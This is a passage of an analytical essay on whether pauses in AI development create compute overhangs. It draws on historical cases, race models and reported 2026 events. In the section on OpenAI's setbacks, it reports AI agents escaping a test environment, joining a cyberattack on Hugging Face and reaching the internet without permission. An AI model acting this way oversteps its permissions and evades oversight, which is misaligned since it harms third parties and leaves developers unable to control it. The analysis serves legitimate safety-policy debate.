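| Battleships | 18 | 15 | 17 | 23 |
| Fleet carriers | 0 | 5 | 7 | 28 |
| Escort carriers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 71 |
| Destroyers | 103 | 127 | 171 | 377 |
| All types | 365 | 394 | 790 | 6,768 |

Battleships, the ships that the treaties restricted most, show no catch-up in numbers. The Naval History and Heritage Command counts 59 completed American battleships. The navy built 49 of them in the 34 years before the treaty and ten from 1937 to 1944, or about 1.4 a year in both periods. The later ships were much bigger, so tonnage would look more like catch-up, but the navy never built the 20 or so battleships it had missed during the break.

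The timing also points to the war as the main cause of the growth. The treaty limits lapsed at the end of 1936, yet in June 1939 the navy had only 29 more ships than in 1923. More than half of the ships it had in August 1945 were amphibious or patrol vessels.

Aircraft carriers make the best case for an overhang, because the treaties limited them while their aircraft kept improving. But bean argued that any war between the United States and Japan would have led to a huge building programme, and that without the war the US Navy would not have had more than 30 fleet carriers in 1945, even if there had been no treaties. The figures don't show how much of the increase in carriers came from the end of the limits and how much from the start of the war.

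Naval Gazing reports that the long break did "terrible damage" to the private British companies that built battleships, which is the effect Heninger expected a ban to have. David Beatty, a British delegate, had wanted to keep building slowly instead, but lost the argument.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, which Heninger's study does not discuss, looks more like an overhang. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, according to the National Security Archive, and the United States stopped on 31 October. No tests took place at the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan from November 1958 until September 1961, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023). Both governments stopped for reasons other than running out of weapons to test, so the pause meets Heninger's condition of an outside cause.

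The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. It then carried out some 50 tests in one series, including explosions of about 30 and 50 megatons in late October, according to American records collected by ICAAD, an advocacy group. If those tests had been spread over the 34 months of the moratorium, they would have averaged about three every two months.

The Soviets had prepared to resume nuclear testing while talks on a permanent ban continued. A secret American assessment from that September, the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), concluded that they had been preparing test sites "for many months" in case they decided to resume. It dated the decision to late July, about five weeks before the first test. Time's *The Atom* reported that most military experts and scientists thought such a rapid series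 of tests must have taken at least a year to prepare. The Soviets may also have wanted to try out weapons they had stockpiled without testing.

The Soviets kept preparing for tests while the moratorium was in place, so they could move very quickly once they were willing to test. In this respect, the prepared sites and untested weapons were like the spare chips in a training overhang.

However, a burst of tests doesn't necessarily produce a burst of capability. According to the intelligence estimate, new designs were very unlikely to become usable weapons within the next few months. A later instalment of Time's *The Atom* reported that a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had found that the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States. This shows that the American lead had shrunk, but not that Soviet weapons were any better than they would have been if testing had never stopped.

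The other countries had much less ready. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September, but did not begin its large atmospheric series, Operation Dominic, until April 1962, after months of debate. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* reports that British archives show great reluctance to resume and no strong pressure from soldiers or scientists. So the backlog created by the pause varied between countries, depending largely on whether a government used the time to prepare. President Kennedy afterwards wanted any new agreement to include inspections for test preparations as well as for tests.

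### The Manhattan Project

The first nuclear weapons are a case of intense rivalry without a pause. The United States built them during the Second World War, partly out of fear that Germany would do so first. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) rates explosives by the weight of TNT needed to match one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from around 0.5 kilograms to 2. In 1945 it jumped to about 4,500, some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

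Rivalry explains the spending on the first nuclear weapons, about $23 billion in 2018 prices, and probably their timing, but not the size of the jump in explosive power per kilogram. Splitting atoms releases vastly more energy than any chemical reaction, and a nuclear chain reaction requires a minimum amount of material, so explosives could not have improved gradually from chemical to nuclear. A peacetime project that took until 1965 would still have produced a first bomb thousands of times as powerful as TNT for its weight. Measured by cost, there may have been no jump, since Grace found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons delivered explosive power more cheaply.

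Grace also suggested that physicists recognised the possibility of nuclear weapons only after building them had become worth a huge effort. That is close to an insight overhang, because the industrial capacity existed before the idea.

When rivals only spend more on a known method, the effect is easier to calculate. In a discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post about jumps in 50 technologies, one participant estimated that a secret American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion over five years. The largest known AI projects at the time cost around $100 million. The secret project would spend 10,000 times as much as its competitors, but at the rate AI computing was then growing, this would put it slightly less than four years ahead.

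### How common are large jumps?

In its wider investigation, AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years of progress it represented at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later it should be 610. If it is 800 instead, the extra 190 units represent 95 years of progress. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it represented at least a century of progress, and "robust" if it also stood out clearly from the earlier trend.

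The researchers examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile. At least one such jump occurred in 32 per cent of the trends. Each trend averaged only about one jump every thousand years, but the jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress. Because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, they treat the 32 per cent as an upper limit.

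*A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. Twelve seemed to have made a big jump. It estimated that 8 per cent of technologies would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, based on a guess that a third of the twelve would do so. The estimate rests on one person's quick reading about each technology, but it supports the view that large jumps are uncommon, though not extremely rare.

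Neither figure helps much in judging the jumps that people fear in AI, because the field moves so fast. A sudden hundredfold increase in training compute would equal only about three years of progress at the long-run rate. Even a moderate jump, which AI Impacts defines as ten years of progress, would require a more than two-million-fold increase. AI Impacts estimated that even AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, and it had only a very short trend for comparison.

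One of the ten events looks like an overhang that Heninger's search missed. The *Daily Mail* offered a large prize for flying across the Atlantic before the First World War, but suspended it when the war began. In 1919, Alcock and Brown won the prize in a modified bomber, crossing about four times as fast as the best liners. The war had interrupted the contest, but it had also led to better aircraft. Even so, much of the jump would have happened without the interruption, because aircraft speeds had been rising for years but could not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until an aircraft had enough range to make the trip.

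After a jump, progress usually stayed faster than before. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, progress does not normally return to the old trend after a jump, contrary to the usual picture of an overhang.

### Is computing hardware a special case?

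The best reply to Heninger is that AI differs from most of the technologies in the study. A reader of AI Impacts argued that a technology is usually limited by research into the technology itself. If a government stopped that research, nothing would build up in the meantime. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

This would explain why several hundred graphs showed so little sign of the pattern, and it fits the few partial matches. Air forces paid for the jet engines that later went into record-breaking cars, and for the bomber that crossed the Atlantic. Soviet preparations continued while testing was paused. In each case, work on something essential continued during the pause, and a burst of progress followed. But these three cases were chosen because they ended in a burst, so they can't show how often bursts follow pauses. A fair test would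 include every interrupted technology whose inputs kept improving, and nobody has published one.

However, jet engines never depended on sales to builders of record-breaking cars, whereas AI chips depend on orders from AI companies, which a long pause might reduce. Better chips also wouldn't make up for the engineers who left or the experiments nobody ran during the pause.

A short pause could still plausibly lead to a burst of progress if it ended suddenly, with the chips in place and the research teams intact. Heninger's study is only weak evidence against that. A full return to the earlier trend is much less likely. Even the land speed record did not fully return to its earlier trend, although jet engines had been ready for years.

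## How does competition change speed and caution?

AI companies and governments care a great deal about being first, so they are tempted to skip checks that take time. In theory, the pressure is greatest when rivals are close together, because a developer with a long lead has time to be careful. Events in 2026 only partly fit this theory.

### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

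A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team can see every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by choosing anything below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team will therefore overtake if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* being greater than Δ/*e*. So the most safety the leader can choose without losing the race is

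*s* = Δ/*e*,

or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

Suppose a leader has a capability of 0.7, a follower has 0.5, and their enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with any safety level below 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win, so the follower would cut its precautions and win. With twice the lead, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8. With the original lead and an enmity of 1, it could choose only 0.2.

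A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a rival could gain by doing so. If dropping every precaution would save ten months, the leader in the example is two months ahead. The leader knows the odds and doesn't want a disaster, but takes a 60 per cent risk of one because it would lose if it were more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the average risk when teams know less about each other. If every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

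| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) supports the usual rule, citing work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts the resources towards speed.

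Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A small cut in safety then only slightly improves a team's odds of winning, whereas a follower that can see the leader's position knows exactly how much safety it has to cut to get ahead. Knowing only one's own capability can be better or worse than knowing everyone's. For two fully hostile teams with capabilities that range up to 4, the risk is 8 per cent when each knows only its own capability and 23 per cent when each also knows the other's.

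### Luck, and rivals who can respond

Research involves luck, and the team with the higher score doesn't always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave a team whose score is *d* above its rival's a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is 20, a lead of 0.2 wins 98 per cent of the time. If *m* is 1, it wins 55 per cent of the time, and even a team that dropped every precaution against an equal rival would raise its chance only from 50 to 73 per cent. Cutting corners gains less in a race like that, so it is usually safer.

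Luck also changes the conclusion about information. States compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless small leads decide the race, so it is usually safer for capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. As an example of the harm ignorance can do, they cite the United States' hurry to build the atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

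A wide gap between competitors can also be dangerous. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But between bitter enemies, a wider gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper.

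In all these models, a company can't respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady fraction of the companies' top speed. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible only once either company's AI gets ahead of safety research.

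Suppose two companies' profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If both slow down to keep level with safety research, which we can call pacing, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. Pacing is then worth more to both companies if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above about 10 per cent a year, because the risk cancels out the extra growth. Both companies race when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. The companies count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of risk that the public would not accept.

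People close to the industry disagree about which of these situations it is in. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Samuel Hammond, who thinks the leading American companies feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all stopped. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed. He thought the danger was already so great that a company should stop even if it had to do so alone, and that this would make it easier for others to stop too.

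### What spare hardware does to a lead

None of these models includes spare hardware, but we can use them to get an idea of its effect. In the example, suppose the follower can move chips from customers and experiments to one large training run, which raises its capability from 0.5 to 0.6. The lead falls to 0.1, the leader can now maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If the leader knows the follower can do this, it may cut its precautions before the follower moves any chips.

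A reserve that belongs to the leader has the opposite effect. If only the leader could gain 0.1, its lead would grow to 0.3 and it could adopt a safety level of 0.6. This suggests that who holds the spare hardware matters more than how much there is, but this is an inference from a very simple model, and nobody has tested it.

The danger of a race may also depend on the kind of overhang. When developers only have to scale up a known method, the one with more chips will probably win, so small leads are decisive. When everyone is looking for a missing idea, luck matters more. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, a race to use up a training overhang should be more dangerous than a race to find an insight, other things being equal.

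Spare hardware could also make winning the race more valuable. In an early outline of a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong argued that a state only a few months behind could fall many technological generations behind once the leader's AI began to improve itself. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but in a fast enough intelligence explosion, a much shorter delay could be decisive. More computing power would speed up the leader's progress, but people could no longer supervise so many fast-working AI systems in detail. Shulman and Armstrong also expected the states least worried about the risks to be most likely to take the lead.

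Competition can also reduce slack. Companies that compete for customers have a reason to use every chip, and SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because other developers wanted it. Competing companies also release models often, so each improvement is smaller and the public has already seen something nearly as good. A monopolist with the same chips could go years without using them for large training runs, then improve its models in one big jump.

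Competition pushes developers to put idle chips to use, but it does much less to reduce the compute they could divert from other work to a single training run. In 2026 nearly every AI chip was busy, yet a leading developer could probably have trained a model with about ten times the compute of the largest run so far. Competition also drives spending on the next generation of chips, which adds to the compute a company could divert later.

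In one plausible case, a developer caught up with a rival by drawing on unused resources. Steve Newman recounts in the Second Thoughts essay that insiders nearly all agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI. By the second quarter of 2026, the two looked level. This fits gw's suggestion that OpenAI had built up two years of unused research and a growing stock of chips, and began to use them around March. The timing is suggestive, but better management or a better product would also explain why OpenAI caught up.

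A follower's spare chips threaten the leader only if the follower knows how to use them. Other companies had plenty of hardware and didn't catch up. Newman counted five companies that could afford to develop a leading model and judged that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, were getting poor value for their spending. Meta has never produced a leading general-purpose model, and xAI gave up the use of a whole data centre.

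### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition has weakened some of the safety policies in which developers say when they would stop. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company withdrew its commitment to pause. Anthropic based its argument on what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on.

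The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly.

In the race model, whether a company that keeps its promise regardless makes the world less safe depends on who is behind it. If the leader in the example commits itself to complete safety, the follower can win with a safety level of just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls from 60 to about 20 per cent. But if there is also a third team, with a capability of 0.45, the two followers race each other with a gap of only 0.05 because the leader is no longer competing. The winner's safety level is then 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. Anthropic's argument is therefore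 stronger if several developers are close behind the careful one than if there is a single rival.

A company can encourage restraint by promising to be careful as long as its rivals are. This promise implies a threat to race if they stop, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can give companies a reason to hold back now. It works only if the companies can see what each other is doing. Simply withdrawing a promise gives rivals no reason to hold back.

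Some developers' promises did not depend on what rivals did. Senator Bernie Sanders collected several in a letter that thezvi reproduces. In 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce. OpenAI promised that year to halt development of any model with "critical" capabilities until strong safeguards were in place, and in August 2026 it had to decide how to interpret that promise.

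### OpenAI's setbacks in 2026

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, before OpenAI discovered them on 20 July. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it decided that another model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking abilities and tightened the safeguards around it.

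On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. A developer that skipped monitoring would free about a sixth of the chips used for the two combined, which would be tempting in a close race.

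The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI concluded that the model did have critical hacking abilities, then released it on 3 September with stronger protections against misuse, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). On 20 September an agent being tested again reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI announced a second pause five days later. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on about 23 October, after tightening security and barring internet access.

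OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). MacRumors (2026) reported by 23 November that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol was reaching ChatGPT's paying users.

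The two pauses together lasted about six weeks. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is less than two points, which is too little for the index to measure reliably. The full delay was longer because some research remained suspended between the pauses and engineers had to rebuild the test systems. Parrack estimates it at weeks to months.

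The race model predicts almost no caution between companies as evenly matched as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the pauses at both companies count against it. In August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic too had temporarily stopped some advanced training.

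One reason may be that careless training had begun to hurt the companies. OpenAI had to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and it faced pressure from lawmakers. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, and nothing goes wrong until somebody has won. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might not slow the United States down overall if it avoids such setbacks. Six weeks of pauses is about 12 per cent of a year, so a company that could have prevented both pauses by working a tenth more slowly would have made slightly more progress over the year.

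Other facts fit the model better. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor all the training and testing in which models used tools. Both companies' pauses were temporary, and OpenAI released its most capable model between its two pauses. None of this shows that competition caused the lapses, since a company without rivals can also overlook a security hole.

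### How large is the American lead over China?

Newman estimated in the Second Thoughts essay that Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. The usual estimate was three to six months, but Chinese models tended to do better on benchmarks than in real use. Parrack also thinks the American lead in research is only a few months, and considers computing power the more important advantage. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China.

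Part of China's progress depends on American models. Chinese developers use *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, so each American release also helps them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concludes that slower American progress would also slow China's, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

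Suppose a follower can match each of the leader's releases eight months later, but could advance at only half the leader's speed on its own. The follower stays eight months behind however fast the leader goes. If the leader slows to half speed, its lead in capability shrinks by half over the next eight months and then stops shrinking, because the follower has nothing better to copy. If the leader stops altogether, the follower catches up in eight months and then moves ahead. The argument depends heavily on how fast Chinese developers would progress without American models to learn from, which nobody knows.

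A state that stole the numbers that make up a rival's trained model could erase a lead of many months overnight, but it would still have to run the model on its own chips. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States spent the same absolute amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for running AI systems. With equally good models, it could run about 17 times as many copies.

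The nine-to-one ratio compares countries, but the United States has no single national project. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. A national pool would also have about 3.5 times the compute of the largest American developer. If pooling brought China a similar gain, a combined Chinese project could match a leading American company in one step. This is the clearest way slack could make a national lead unreliable. China would first have to link many different chips in different places, however.

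In the race model, a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety. President Trump has treated the lead as something to preserve. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that after OpenAI's second pause, Trump refused to slow AI development because the United States was "leading China by a lot". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who think this way could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

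### Models that outsiders can't see

The best models are no longer always public. For a time in 2026, only Anthropic's own engineers could use its strongest model, Claude Mythos, for general work. According to MacRumors, Anthropic limited the model to selected companies because it could exploit security flaws as well as find them. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased OpenAI system more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most people first heard of that unreleased system because of the attack.

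Withholding models can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a company steadily improves its best model by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and releases a new version every two months. The public sees steps of 2.5 points. If the company cancels one release, as OpenAI did in September, the next step is five points. If it releases nothing for a year, the public sees a jump of 15 points in a day.

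Competition gives AI developers reasons both to release their models and to keep them secret. A company that needs customers has to release its models, and a rival's release is a reason to hurry. Newman mentions speculation that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-5.5 without much polish. But releasing its best model also lets rivals distil it, and once AI speeds up AI research, a company may gain more by keeping the model to itself than by selling it. Hammond expected that by about January 2027 developers would keep new models private by default. A race between states would probably strengthen the case for secrecy, one of the dangers that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes.

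Hidden progress also makes mutual restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a company can conceal what its AI can do, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Spare hardware would probably increase that lead. Suppose two companies agree to work at half speed, and each can hide its progress for three months. If one secretly works at full speed, it will be ahead by a month and a half of normal progress when the other finds out. If it has enough spare chips to work at twice the normal speed, it will be four and a half months ahead.

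## Would a pause make later progress more sudden?

A pause would give people time for safety research, but it might also leave developers with a large stock of chips that they have not been free to use. Critics of pausing argue that AI would then advance more dangerously than if nobody had stopped. Their argument has four steps:

1. A government or an agreement stops developers from training larger models.
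2. Factories keep making more and better chips, and researchers keep finding better methods.
3. The pause ends.
4. Developers quickly train the models they would have had by then, or something close to them, so years of progress arrive within months.

Even if all four of the critics' steps are correct, the pause did harm overall only if the jump was bad enough to outweigh whatever the pause achieved.

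### The case for starting early

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it would give people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. According to a passage reproduced in the forum discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination would be for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly, partly because an early start would probably mean "less of a compute overhang".

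OpenAI favored slowing down later. In the same document, it expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical moments, and it suggested that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit the growth of their training compute. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the reason for waiting: time is worth more once powerful AI has begun to arrive than it is beforehand.

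Some readers doubted that an early start would mean a small overhang. One pointed out that developers in 2023 were still far from the largest runs they could manage, so an AGI built then could have been scaled up much further. Later events support this, since GPT-6 Astra used 47 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which came three and a half years earlier. Another reader suspected that OpenAI had found a safety argument for what it wanted to do anyway, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, was later raising money to make more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* makes the same charge. This argument isn't conclusive, because more chips would bring forward both the start and the end of the dangerous period, and would shorten it only if they moved the end by more.

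The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a broader case against pausing in a 2023 online debate, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Belrose thought safety researchers learn mainly by trying their ideas on advanced models and fixing what goes wrong. A pause would leave them with old models, and the jump in capabilities afterwards would give them little time with the new ones. Most pause proposals would let chip development continue, and Belrose expected computing power per dollar to grow 16-fold over ten years. Countries outside the pause would catch up, so governments would face pressure to lift it all at once.

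According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a little faster than the long-run rate for all notable models. At that pace, a 16-fold increase takes less than two years, so a decade of cheaper chips would produce only a modest jump unless companies also became willing to spend much more on a single training run.

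Short pauses are even less of a problem. Alexander explains the overhang argument with a six-month pause, after which AI would progress "in one giant jump", but six months of growth at the current rate is only a 2.2-fold increase.

### Catching up or resuming

The size of the jump depends on what developers can do when a pause ends. Zach Stein-Perlman described two simple models in the AI Impacts essay that defines a training overhang. In the *catch-up model*, developers return to where they would have been without the pause. In the *resume model*, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped, so a two-year pause permanently delays their progress by two years.

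Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-6 Astra's, and would normally grow fivefold a year. Suppose also that a two-year pause starts now. The last column of figures shows a case halfway between the two models, in which developers make up one of the two lost years.

| Time from now | No pause | Catch-up model | Resume model | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pause | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
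| 2 years (pause ends) | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 years | 1.25 × 10²⁹ | 1.25 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 4 years | 6.25 × 10²⁹ | 6.25 × 10²⁹ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.25 × 10²⁹ |

When the pause ends, training compute jumps 25-fold in the catch-up model, fivefold in the halfway case, and not at all in the resume model. Developers now take a year to increase training compute fivefold.

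Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay somewhere in between, but didn't know where. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each run how to do the next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise it (*An Alien Mind*, 2026). A team that went straight from 10²⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would face two years' worth of surprises in a single run. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and user data, which help developers make further progress. Developers would have gone without much of this during the pause.

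The resume model is also unrealistic. Developers grow their runs fivefold a year because that is as fast as they can get the chips and money, and after a pause they might already have both. A cautious developer could cover the 25-fold gap in two fivefold steps. If each step took two months of preparation and four months of training, the developer would finish within a year. The need for experience would then spread the jump over several months but not prevent it.

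Training also takes time. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that leading runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, and estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. So even in the catch-up model, the first much larger AI model might take months to appear after the pause ended.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the middle case mathematically. In its scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at nearly everything. Compute doubles every six months, but research speed depends on the square root of compute and so doubles every year. If a developer pauses for the first 12 months while its stock of chips keeps growing, it restarts with twice the research speed. By the paper's formula, it then makes the same progress in about 11 months instead of 18, which is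 considerably faster than normal but not a leap. The 12-month pause therefore delays it by about five months.

A developer or country that pauses alone loses no lasting lead in the model where it can catch up fully, but its progress jumps. In the model where it can only resume from where it stopped, there is no jump, but its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. People who oppose a pause often warn of both a jump and a lost lead. Both can happen to some extent, but not in full, because the more a developer catches up, the less lead it loses.

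### The 32,000-fold jump

One forum commenter calculated that a three-year pause would end with a 32,000-fold jump in the effective computing power developers could put into a single training run. The commenter multiplied three factors. Three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each providing four times as much computing power for the money as the last, would contribute a factor of 64. Better methods would contribute another factor of at least 64, and companies would double their spending on the largest run every year, for a factor of eight.

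The hardware factor is far too high. The commenter based it on how much faster one gaming card ran AI models than the card before it. But Nvidia has released a new generation only about every two years, so three generations would take about six years. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, or by a factor of 3.3 over three years.

The estimate for methods is closer. At the 3.5-fold annual rate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, methods would improve 43-fold in three years. The spending factor looks low, since the cost of the largest training runs has recently grown about 3.5-fold a year, which is also 43-fold over three years.

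| Source of growth over three years | Commenter's factor | Factor at recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 64 | 3.3 |
| Better methods | 64 | 43 |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 43 |
| All three multiplied | about 32,800 | about 6,100 |

Without a pause, three years of progress at recent rates would produce a 6,100-fold increase. The catch-up model predicts a jump of the same size after the pause if everything except the largest runs carries on as before. The commenter's total is more than five times higher, which would put developers about seven months ahead of where they would have been without a pause. The commenter doesn't explain how a pause could put them ahead.

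Even 6,100 is too high an estimate of the sudden part. The commenter expected a pause to stop only the largest training runs, while research on smaller models continued. As developers found better methods, they would use them in the smaller models, so most of the 43-fold improvement would arrive gradually during the pause. That leaves a sudden increase of about 26-fold using the commenter's estimate of spending, or about 140-fold using Epoch AI's. Some methods work well only in very large models, so part of the 43-fold improvement would still arrive after the pause.

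Spending is the least certain of the three. Companies would have to be willing to pay 43 times as much for a training run after three years of earning nothing from larger models. After GPT-3, Andy Jones expected companies to pay for much larger runs within months, but they took years. If companies spent no more on the first run after the pause than before, cheaper hardware alone would make that run only 3.3 times as large.

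### Would the chips still arrive?

The second step of the argument assumes that factories keep producing chips at the same rate during a pause. But chip makers and cloud companies would have less reason to expand if their biggest customers stopped training larger models.

Pausing final training runs would at first reduce demand for chips only slightly, because developers use most of their chips for other work. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers, according to Epoch AI, and final training runs made up about a tenth of its research spending the year before. If those proportions are typical, stopping the final runs would free only about 5 per cent of the company's compute. Someone else would probably want the freed chips, since customers are already short of them.

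A company that restricts work on one model can easily find other uses for its chips, as OpenAI did in August 2026. After it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that about 85 per cent of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers switched to work that the new rules didn't cover.

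This was only a week at one company, and OpenAI was paying for the chips either way. A long pause could have a much larger effect on new orders, because companies now build data centres expecting future models to earn far more than present ones. The effect would take time, because most of the chips due to arrive during a one- or two-year pause are already on order. Over ten years, investment could fall a great deal.

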